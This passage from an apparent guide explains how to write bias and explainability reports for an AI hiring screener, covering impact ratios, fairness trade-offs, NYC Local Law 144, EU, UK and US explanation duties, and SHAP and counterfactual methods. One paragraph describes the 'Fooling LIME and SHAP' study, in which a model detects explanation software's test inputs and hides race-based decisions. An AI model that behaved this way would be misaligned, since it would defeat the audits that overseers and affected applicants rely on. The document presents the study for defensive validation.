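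The rule also works poorly when a tool selects nearly everyone. If the tool selected 99% of men and 90% of women, the ratio would be 0.91, which satisfies the rule, but women would be ten times as likely as men to be rejected.

### Low ratios that arise by chance

Suppose a small employer's tool selects 8 of 20 men and 6 of 20 women. The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.875. A lottery that picked 14 winners from the same 40 people would choose seven from each group only 26% of the time. Any other split gives a ratio of 0.75 or less, so a fair lottery would fail the four-fifths rule about three times in four.

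With 4,000 applicants, chance matters much less. The 95% confidence interval for women in B against men in A runs from about 0.52 to 0.72, entirely below 0.8. For sex alone it runs from 0.71 to 0.84, and for race alone from 0.76 to 0.93. These last two intervals include 0.8 but not 1, so both differences are probably real, but the analyst cannot be sure whether either true ratio is above or below 0.8. The ratio of 0.84 for race passes the four-fifths rule, but it is also good evidence that the tool selects group B less often.

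None of this is direct evidence about version 2.1. According to the model card, 40 of the vendor's 4,000 test applicants moved across the threshold between versions. If 40 of the applicants in the report also crossed it, and all of them were women in B who lost their interviews, that group's ratio would fall from 0.61 to 0.41. If all 40 were women in B who gained interviews, it would rise to 0.80. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range is wide enough that the vendor should rescore the old applications with version 2.1 before anyone relies on the report.

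### Error rates, calibration and why the measures conflict

A selection rate does not show whether the tool chose the right people. To check this, the analyst needs a separate judgement of who deserved an interview, such as the recruiters' blind readings in the risk assessment. The analyst can then calculate the share of deserving applicants the tool rejected and the share of undeserving applicants it passed. The tool has equal error rates if each share is the same in every group.

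A tool is calibrated across groups if applicants with the same score are equally likely to deserve an interview, whichever group they belong to. For a pass-or-fail result, the nearest equivalent is that the same share of passing applicants in each group deserve an interview.

A tool usually cannot meet all of these fairness criteria when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of applicants who deserve an interview. Suppose two new groups, X and Y, have 1,000 applicants each, and in both groups the tool wrongly rejects 20% of deserving applicants and wrongly passes 10% of undeserving ones.

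| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Deserve an interview | 500 | 200 |
| Deserving applicants passed | 400 | 160 |
| Undeserving applicants passed | 50 | 80 |
| Total passed | 450 | 240 |
| Share of passed applicants who deserve it | 89% | 67% |

The error rates are equal, but a recruiter has more reason to doubt a pass from group Y than one from group X. The selection rates are also far apart, with a ratio of 0.53. The vendor could make a pass equally reliable in both groups by cutting the undeserving applicants passed in Y from 80 to 20, since 160 out of 180 is also 89%. But then the tool would wrongly pass 2.5% of undeserving applicants in Y and 10% in X, so the error rates would no longer be equal.

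The conflict follows from arithmetic. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *m* the share of deserving applicants rejected, *f* the share of undeserving applicants passed, and *v* the share of passed applicants who deserve it. The tool passes *p*(1 − *m*) deserving applicants per head of the group. For a pass to have reliability *v*, it must pass (1 − *v*)/*v* undeserving applicants for each of them. Dividing by the undeserving share of the group, 1 − *p*, gives

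*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

If *v* and *m* are the same in both groups and *p* is not, *f* has to differ, unless the tool never passes an undeserving applicant or never passes a deserving one. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result for scores in 2016. They showed that a calibrated score can have the same average among the deserving members of both groups, and the same average among the undeserving members of both groups, only if the base rates are equal or the score predicts perfectly.

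Equal selection rates are even harder to combine with equal error rates. The tool selects a share *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f* of each group. If the base rates differ, these shares can match only when 1 − *m* equals *f*, which means that the tool selects qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rate. Even a tool that made no errors would select 50% of group X and 20% of group Y. If the base rates are the same, the measures don't conflict, so the vendor can't attribute a gap in any of them to such a conflict.

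The best-known dispute of this kind was over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 45% of those who were black as higher risk, compared with 23% of those who were white. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a given rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims could be true because the two groups had different recorded rates of reoffending.

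One argument for comparing error rates is that they take qualifications into account, whereas requiring equal selection rates can penalise a tool for real differences between applicants. But error rates depend on someone's judgement of who is qualified. Suppose 300 applicants in group Y deserve an interview, but the recruiters recognise only 200 of them. If the tool rejects the other 100, the analyst will count those rejections as correct. Selection rates do not depend on anyone's view of who deserves an interview, so they cannot conceal this kind of bias.

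US law in effect treats a gap in selection rates between groups as a starting point, and the employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, frames the question in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* as whether a screening device measures "what the job requires". For the screening tool, it would make sense to report selection rates for every group and then look closely at wrongful rejections wherever the gap is large. As with any acceptance criterion, the employer should choose the deciding measure before seeing the results.

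### Causes and remedies

A low ratio does not show what caused it, so the analyst should first check whether men and women applied for different jobs. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply for a job where the tool passes half of each, while 200 men and 800 women apply for another where it passes a fifth of each. Overall it passes 440 of 1,000 men and 260 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.59, although it passes men and women at the same rate within each job. Combining jobs can also hide a gap if women pass at a lower rate than men in one job and a higher rate in another.

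If the difference remains within each job, the analyst looks at the model's inputs. The model might count only full-time years as experience, which would disadvantage people who worked part-time. The vendor could retrain it to include part-time years and score the same 4,000 applicants again. If the rate for women in B rose from 25% to 31% and the rate for men in A fell from 41% to 40%, the ratio would rise from 0.61 to about 0.78. The input would then account for much but not all of the gap. The analyst should also check whether the retrained model makes more mistakes.

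In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests for people of different races or sexes. This rules out the simpler fix of keeping the model and giving each of these groups its own threshold. Lowering the threshold for everyone is lawful, but it does not necessarily raise the ratio, and it gives recruiters more interviews to conduct.

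### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires an annual "bias audit" of certain hiring and promotion tools. An independent auditor writes the audit, which is essentially a bias report. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

The law covers a tool that gives a score, classification or recommendation and "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rule, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The threshold of 60 would bring the screening tool under the law for a job at a New York office. An employer could argue that it did not need an audit if its recruiters read every application and gave the score no more weight than a covering letter.

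An auditor must be able to exercise objective and impartial judgement. The rule excludes anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. It also excludes anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or vendor or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors. A vendor may arrange an independent audit for all its customers, but each employer remains responsible for ensuring that a valid audit exists.

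The auditor must calculate:

- the selection rate for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two;
- for a tool that gives scores, the "scoring rate" instead, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample;
- the impact ratio for each of these groups;
- the number of people whose group is unknown.

The auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify the exclusion and still report the group's size and rate. The required categories do not include age or disability.

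Men and women can have the same scoring rate but different chances of getting an interview. Suppose the median score in the example is 52, and half the men and half the women score above it. The impact ratio is then 1.00. But the employer interviews applicants who score 60 or higher, which 40% of men and 31% of women do, so the impact ratio for interviews is 0.775.

The audit must normally use historical data from actual use of the tool. Employers may pool their data, even from different kinds of job, but an employer that has already used the tool may rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own data. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data and must explain where it came from. The city has not defined "statistically significant" or set requirements for test data.

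Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary on its website with the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of people in each group, each group's rates and ratios, and the number of people whose group is unknown. The employer must also state when it began using the tool, and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before use.

Local Law 144 does not set a pass mark. An employer could publish the ratio of 0.61 for women in B and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. The audit is therefore a disclosure requirement, and it can work only if applicants, regulators or lawyers find the figures and act on them.

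The worked example in the city's rule shows how easily readers could misread a bias report. Its lowest impact ratio is 0.979 by sex and 0.84 by race. Among groups that combine sex and race, Native American women have a ratio of 0.789, just under four fifths. But the example includes only 17 Native American women, and the tool selected 7 of them. Selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90.

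### What researchers found in the published audits

Gerchick and colleagues, at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three universities, spent over a year looking for these audits. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The rest did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used a covered tool for jobs in the city, and employers have wide latitude to decide whether the law applies to them.

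In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. A single audit can include more than a dozen small groups, and some will have low ratios by chance, so the 53% figure does not mean that half the tools discriminate.

Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor reported that some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several, far more applicants were in the unknown category than in all the others. Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds on how much this could matter by assuming first that everyone with missing data belonged to one group and had been rejected, then that they all belonged to it and had been selected.

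For the screening tool, 250 applicants left the form blank. Counting them all as rejected women in B would lower that group's selection rate to 125 out of 750, or 17%, while counting them all as selected women in B would raise it to 375 out of 750, or 50%. With the rate for men in A held at 41%, the impact ratio could be anything from 0.41 to 1.22. The analyst can narrow this range by checking how many of the 250 the tool selected. If it selected 90, the ratio must lie between 0.46 and 0.89.

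With the wide bounds, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. These bounds allow for everybody with missing data belonging to one group, which the researchers acknowledge is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants were distributed like the known ones, the share fell to 28%. A ratio of 0.85 is still not reassuring if it leaves out a large proportion of the applicants.

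About 16% of the reports used test data, and for another 9% the researchers could not determine what kind of data the auditor had used. Some of the test data had little to do with the tools. One auditor generated fake applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores tend to produce similar rates for every group, however the tool scores real people.

Several employers posted audits with many identical results, apparently because the figures came from the same analysis of pooled data. An applicant to one of these companies could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from that company. Auditors also calculated impact ratios differently. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor divides each group's rate by that of the most-selected group.

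Some auditors added verdicts that the law does not require. One stated whether each tool had "passed", even when it lacked group data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no tool that the auditor had failed. They recommend published guidelines for such verdicts, a central public archive of audits, metrics based on the thresholds employers actually use, and a requirement that employers register a valid audit before using a tool. The archive would probably cost the least. Some employers had replaced their old audit with the new one at the same web address, which makes it hard to see whether a tool has improved.

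### The Comptroller's audit and the changes of 2026

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential cases.

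The 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells such audits and so gains from stricter enforcement. No tribunal has ruled on the potential violations, but the comparison is still damaging to the department because both reviews covered the same companies. All 32 companies had published something, so a review of them cannot show how many employers use a covered tool and publish nothing, which may be the more common violation.

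The department relied mainly on complaints to find such employers. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to complain about a hiring tool, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department received only two complaints about hiring tools in the two years the Comptroller examined, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). That count is a poor measure of compliance if most callers end up at the wrong agency. Applicants also rarely know enough about a tool to complain about it.

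The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and more help from the city's technology office. Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why there were so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations that nobody complains about, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. So the department may get better at reviewing the audits it sees but still miss employers that never commissioned one.

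Since then, the department has gained money, staff and a new research and analytics division under Sam Levine, who became commissioner in 2026, and it has made algorithmic decisions one of its priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. Fines are modest for a large employer. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, with a maximum fine of $500 for the first and $1,500 for each later one, so 30 days without a valid audit could cost up to $44,000, plus any fines for missing notices.

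The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, and a Council bill from May 2026 would create an office within the department to receive complaints about AI. Neither measure changes the required calculations. In Illinois, amendments in force since January 2026 prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require notice to workers, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

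Federal policy has moved in the opposite direction. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintentional discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These appear to be the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, which contain the four-fifths rule. The Justice Department has also accused the EEOC of breaking civil rights law by issuing guidelines that effectively pressured employers to consider race, according to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws*.

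If the guidelines were withdrawn, the Civil Rights Act would still allow claims over "disparate impact" (unjustified harm to a group from a practice that looks neutral). New York City would also keep its impact ratio formula, because the city wrote it into its own rule. But employers elsewhere would lose a familiar benchmark and might see less reason to calculate the ratios.

### Collecting the data needed for the test

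Testing whether a tool treats ethnic groups differently requires knowing the applicants' ethnicity. Applicants may reasonably fear that an employer who asks for it will use it against them, and a leak of other sensitive data, such as their health conditions, could do serious harm. But if the employer never asks about ethnicity, it cannot calculate the ratio of 0.61.

Some analysts infer missing demographic information from names or addresses, which New York does not allow for bias audits. This is intrusive, and wrong guesses tend to make a gap look smaller. Suppose a tool selects 40% of one group and 25% of another of the same size, a ratio of 0.63. If a random 20% of each group is misclassified as belonging to the other, the analyst will see rates of 37% and 28%, a ratio of 0.76.

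Under New York's rule, an employer without enough group data can use test data instead, so it has little incentive to collect real data from applicants. A better method is a voluntary form that applicants fill in separately from the application. The employer stores the answers where neither recruiters nor the model can use them, and an analyst links them to the results only for the bias test.

In the EU, the GDPR prohibits using especially sensitive data, including ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not in this category, so an employer can usually test for differences between men and women, or between older and younger applicants, under the ordinary data protection rules. Testing for differences by ethnicity or disability is harder because it involves data covered by the prohibition.

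The original AI Act contained an exception in Article 10(5), but only for providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendments replaced it with a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers of those systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The employer can therefore now rely on it as well as the vendor. The use of the data must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and the organisation must:

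- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough;
- limit reuse of the data and protect them, for instance by replacing names with codes;
- control and record who has access;
- keep other parties from receiving or seeing the data;
- delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the storage period ends;
- record why it needed them.

Article 4a gives the organisation permission but does not oblige applicants to answer. The organisation still needs one of the GDPR's ordinary legal grounds for using personal data.

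The restriction on sharing makes the screening tool harder to assess, because the employer holds the applicants' answers and the vendor holds the model. The employer can get round this by calculating the results itself and sending the vendor only the totals, such as 125 selected out of 500. The vendor can identify a problem from these totals without knowing who the applicants are. For very small groups, however, even a total can reveal something about an individual.

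### Language models without a selection rate

If a language model scores applications or recommends whom to interview, the analyst can calculate selection rates as before. But if the model only summarises each application for a recruiter, it makes no selections, so there are no rates to compare, although a lukewarm summary could still keep someone from getting an interview. Local Law 144 may not apply in that case, since it covers tools that produce a score, category, recommendation or ranking.

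Analysts can test a hiring model with matched pairs. They take a real application, change one detail that suggests sex or ethnicity, usually the name, and compare the model's outputs for the two versions. Economists had earlier used this method to test human employers. For a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with white-sounding names received about 50% more replies than those with Black-sounding names.

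Suppose the analyst has the model summarise 500 applications twice, once with a name typical of each of two groups. Readers who cannot see the names judge which summary in each pair is more favourable. They find no difference in 410 pairs, rate the first group's summary more favourable in 60 and the second group's in 30. If the name made no difference, a split at least this uneven among the other 90 pairs would occur only about 0.2% of the time. The analyst should also run some applications twice with the same name to measure how much the summaries vary by chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same request.

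Kate Glazko and colleagues at the University of Washington tested GPT-4 in a similar way in 2024. They compared one CV with versions that added an award, a scholarship and other achievements connected with a disability. The additions should have helped, but in 60 trials the model ranked the improved CV first only about a quarter of the time. GPT-4 is an old model and the study used a single person's CV, so the figure is weak evidence about current products. Testers can repeat the method on any new version in an afternoon, without collecting sensitive data about real applicants.

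A test that changes details such as names covers only the details the analyst thinks of changing. A model might ignore names and still write weaker summaries for people who describe their work modestly or in non-native English. If those ways of writing are more common in one group, that group will do worse. Names suggest class and age as well as ethnicity, so the analyst should use several for each group. For a chatbot that answers applicants' questions, the analyst may instead have to count how often it refuses to help or gives wrong information to each group.

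## Explainability reports

Few laws require a document called an explainability report. Organisations write one because they have a legal duty to explain certain decisions, or because validators want to see how a model works before they approve it. The format varies, but a usable report on the screening tool would include:

- the audience and its question, such as a rejected applicant who wants to know why she scored 55, or a validator who wants to know which inputs matter most;
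- the method behind the explanations, with its settings and the version of the model;
- a global explanation of how the model treats applicants in general;
- individual explanations of particular scores;
- tests of faithfulness (whether an explanation matches what the model computes) and stability (whether it stays the same when someone repeats the analysis or makes a trivial change to the application);
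- known limits of the method;
- the wording that the employer will send to applicants.

Global and individual explanations can give very different impressions. Suppose 800 of the employer's 10,000 applicants have a career gap, which lowers each of their scores by 10 points and doesn't affect the other applicants. The average effect over all applicants is 0.8 points, so a chart of the most important inputs would show career gaps near the bottom, even though those 10 points decide whether many of the 800 get an interview.

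The vendor's developers usually write the report, since they have the model and the data. A validator who did not help build the model should repeat the tests, and someone at the employer should check the wording for applicants against the results. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has published guidance on explaining AI decisions with the Alan Turing Institute. Under the ICO's *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*, an organisation that buys a system is mainly responsible for ensuring that it can explain decisions, and may need to run a second model alongside a product that offers no explanations. The ICO's *Documentation* lists what to record, including why the organisation chose a model that people cannot follow, which tools it uses to explain the results, and how staff turn statistical output into plain language.

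### Transparency, interpretability, explanation and justification

A system is transparent if people can see the facts about it, such as its code, data and purpose. A model is interpretable if a person can follow how it gets from an input to an output. A company that publishes all 73 billion parameters of a language model is transparent about them, but nobody can follow the model's calculation by reading them. If a vendor scores applicants with a secret ten-line points table, its model is interpretable but not transparent.

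An explanation is an account of why a model produced a particular result. The model doesn't have to be interpretable, because software can estimate which inputs affected the result even when nobody can follow the calculation.

A justification gives reasons to think the result was right. "Your career gap lowered your score below 60" may be a true explanation, but it doesn't justify the rejection if career gaps are irrelevant to the job. An employer can also justify a rejection that it cannot explain. For example, a hospital is right to reject an applicant for a nursing post who has no licence to practise, even if nobody knows why the tool gave her a score of 31.

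The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* combines explanation with justification by describing the main aim of explaining a decision as justifying it to the person affected. Applicants want both, but a test of the model can support only the explanation, so the writer should keep the two in separate sentences.

### A Shapley-value calculation

One popular method, SHAP, comes from game theory. In 1953 the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the gains from a joint project fairly among the participants. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted it to machine learning in 2017. SHAP divides the score among the inputs in the same way.

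Suppose an applicant with long experience and a career gap scores 55. The analyst compares her with a baseline applicant who has little experience and no gap, replacing the baseline applicant's details with hers one at a time.

| Details taken from the applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 50 |
| Experience alone | 70 |
| Career gap alone | 45 |
| Both | 55 |

The effect of the gap depends on the order of the swaps. It costs 5 points if the analyst adds it first (50 to 45) and 15 if the analyst adds it after the experience (70 to 55). The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

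- experience: ½ × (70 − 50) + ½ × (55 − 45) = +15
- career gap: ½ × (45 − 50) + ½ × (55 − 70) = −10

The two values add up to +5, the difference between her score and the baseline. Shapley values always add up to this difference, which is much of their appeal, because an analyst can present them as a full account of the score.

A counterfactual explanation instead states what would have changed the result, such as "Without the gap, you would have scored 70 and got an interview." Someone who thought the Shapley value of −10 meant that the gap lowered the score by 10 points would expect 65. Both scores are above the threshold of 60, but if the threshold were 68, that reader would wrongly conclude that the gap made no difference to the result. The counterfactual is better for an applicant who wants to know why she didn't get an interview, but it is selective. More experience might also have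 raised her score above 60, and the writer chooses which change to mention.

Shapley values also depend on the baseline. Suppose the analyst compares her with a typical invited applicant, who has even more experience, no gap and a score of 75. Swapping in her experience gives 70 as before, since that again describes someone with her experience and no gap. Suppose swapping in only her gap gives 62. The calculation becomes:

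- experience: ½ × (70 − 75) + ½ × (55 − 62) = −6
- career gap: ½ × (62 − 75) + ½ × (55 − 70) = −14

Her experience has gone from the best thing about her application to a weakness, although she and the model are the same. Both results are correct, because the first compares her with a beginner and the second with the people who got interviews. The counterfactual score of 70 doesn't depend on the baseline. A report that gives Shapley values without naming the baseline is therefore close to useless, and telling her in a letter that "your experience counted against you" would mislead her unless the letter added "compared with the people we invited".

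Two inputs require four scores, but real models have more inputs, and 20 require more than a million scores. The software therefore usually estimates the values from a sample and can give slightly different answers each time. Many of the combinations also describe people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 20 years of experience. The model may give odd scores for those combinations, which then affect the explanation of a real person's score.

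### Explanation duties in the EU

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must include, where applicable, information that helps to explain the output. The provider owes this duty to the deployer, such as an employer, so a job applicant cannot demand anything under it.

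Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person affected by a decision, such as a job applicant, can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system, in nearly all the listed uses, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if a recruiter made the final decision. For hiring tools, the high-risk rules on which the right depends start on 2 December 2027.

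An employer might answer, "The tool scored you 55, our threshold is 60, and a recruiter who read your application agreed." That explains the system's role, but it may not cover the main elements of the decision, since it leaves out the career gap.

The GDPR already gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, and Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not provide one. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her a poor risk. The credit agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it showed her suggested very good credit. An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought she should get the formula, her value for each factor and a list of other people's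 scores for comparison.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The system must be explained even if it is complex. The court suggested that the Austrian court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. By that standard, "without the gap, 70" would be a good start on explaining the screening tool's result.

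A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally refused access when a trade secret was involved. But the ruling did not require companies to give people enough information to verify an explanation themselves. An applicant who hears that she would have scored 70 has to trust the figure or complain to a regulator, and the regulator would need the faithfulness tests in the explainability report to check it.

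This GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. In its SCHUFA judgment of 2023, the same court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it. An employer is therefore unlikely to be exempt just because a recruiter approves every rejection, if the recruiter approves hundreds an hour.

### Credit notices in the United States

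For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required US lenders that refuse credit to tell the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to get them. Lenders cannot simply cite their internal standards or a failing score, as the consumer advocacy group NCLC (2026) points out.

*Comment for 1002.9*, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on the rule, requires the reasons to be factors that the lender actually scored and to include every principal one. The agency says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A lender need not describe how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. An applicant might learn less from this than from a counterfactual, because she would not know whether another six months at her address would have changed the decision.

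Under the commentary, a lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with either the average for people who only just passed or the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 30 points for payment history and 10 for length of residence. If all applicants average 45 and 15, payment history is her weakest factor, at 15 points below average. If those who only just passed average 34 and 20, length of residence is her weakest factor, at 10 points below average. A lender that gave only one reason could lawfully name either factor.

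The CFPB applied these rules to machine learning in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which said that lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew that circular and a later one on notices and sample forms, as its *Withdrawn Guidance* shows. Regulation B still requires lenders that use machine learning to give specific and accurate reasons. A rule that took effect in July 2026 removed disparate impact from the regulation and made other changes to fair lending law, but the main amendments listed in Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) do not concern the notices that give these reasons.

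### UK law and the ICO's guidance

The UK generally banned significant decisions made without human involvement, with narrow exceptions, but now permits more of them with safeguards. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. One safeguard is that the person must be given information about the decision. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO's draft guidance, interprets this as an explanation of the particular outcome and the aspects of the person's case that influenced it, so repeating the privacy notice would not be enough. The person must also be able to have a human review the decision on request. Spot checks by the organisation do not meet that requirement, so the employer's practice of rereading rejected applications would not replace an appeal route for applicants.

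Many employers may not realise that these rules apply to them. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many who automate recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions for part of the process, according to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

The older guidance from the ICO and the Turing Institute is still useful for writing the report. It distinguishes six types of explanation:

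- rationale: why the system reached this result;
- responsibility: who built and runs the system, and whom to ask for a review;
- data: what information the organisation used, and where it came from;
- fairness: what it did to avoid bias, and whether it treated this person equitably;
- safety and performance: how accurate, secure and reliable the system is;
- impact: how the system may affect the person and society.

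For each type, an organisation can explain its process or the particular outcome. For example, it could tell a job applicant "We tested the tool on 4,000 applications", which explains the process, or "We took your career gap from page two of your CV", which explains the outcome. Only the second would let the applicant notice that the software had misread a date.

The ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* describes the guidance as good practice, and the guidance has no statutory force. The ICO is reviewing it because of the new law. In November 2026 the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming, so an employer that writes its report now may have to revise it.

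### Experiments on explanation methods

An analyst can test faithfulness by changing the inputs listed in an explanation and checking whether the score changes as predicted. For the screening tool, the analyst could take 200 applications with career gaps, remove the gaps and score the applications again. If the explanations listed the gap as a reason for a low score but most of the scores barely changed, the explanations were wrong.

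In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a model to its answer. They replaced the model's learned parameters with random numbers, so that it could no longer recognise anything, and ran the methods again. Some methods produced nearly the same highlights as before. Those highlights looked convincing because they traced the edges of objects, but they could not have been showing what the model had learned.

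Different methods can also give different explanations of the same model. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four real datasets. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, and sometimes about whether an input raised or lowered the result. The data scientists interviewed for the paper had no principled way to settle such conflicts, and some just used the method they liked best. A vendor could exploit this by running all six and reporting only the one that ranks career gaps lowest. The validator should therefore agree on the method with the vendor before anyone sees the results.

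A dishonest developer can also build a model that deceives explanation software, as Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). LIME and SHAP, two widely used explanation methods, feed a model many artificial variations of a real case, and those variations often look unlike real data. The researchers built a model that judged real defendants by race alone but switched to a harmless rule when it detected the artificial cases. The explanation software then mostly reported the harmless factor. A validator can guard against this by testing pairs of realistic applications that differ in one respect, and by looking at results for real groups, as a bias assessment report does.

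Even a faithful explanation can mislead its readers. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use two popular tools and surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools' charts too much, and few could correctly describe what the charts showed. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

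That last result affects the employer's main safeguard, which depends on recruiters catching at least two thirds of wrongful rejections. If they caught 70% in a trial without explanations, and the vendor then adds a panel that shows a plausible reason for every low score, the rate could fall below two thirds. The employer should repeat the trial with the panel switched on.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

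In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She argues that an explanation cannot be completely faithful to an opaque model, because it would then be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the person who reads it can't tell whether their case is one of them.

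She also denied that opaque models are generally more accurate when the data consist of meaningful items such as age or years of experience. Her example was a short list of rules for predicting whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years. The rules predicted an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. They predicted no arrest for everyone else. The rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, the commercial tool that ProPublica had investigated.

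An interpretable model can also reveal faults that accuracy figures don't show. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described an interpretable model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and had learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals gave them more intensive care, but using the model to decide whom to send home could have killed people. Doctors could see the error in the model and remove it.

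One reply to Rudin is that an explanation can be true without reproducing the whole model. The counterfactual "Without the gap, 70" is exactly right if someone has run the model on the changed application and got 70. Her argument is strongest against methods that approximate a model with a simpler one, and weaker against counterfactuals.

Another reply is that rules and points tables work well on a list of facts about a person, but not on raw text or images, where large neural networks have been far more accurate. For example, there is no obvious ten-line set of rules that could replace a tool that reads whole CVs. Interpretable models can also take more expert time to build, and are easier for competitors to copy and for applicants to game.

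People don't always use simple models better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, describes experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who saw a small, clear model were better at predicting what it would do. But they were no better at deciding when to follow it, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, possibly because they had too much information to take in.

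Much of the disagreement about the screening tool depends on a measurement that the vendor can make. It could build a points table from the same inputs and test it on the same 4,000 applications. If the points table agreed with the recruiters on 79% of them and the current model agreed with the recruiters on 80%, the approver would weigh 40 extra errors against a score that anyone could check by hand. The report should include this comparison, because the ICO's list includes recording whether the organisation could have used a fully interpretable method and, if not, why.

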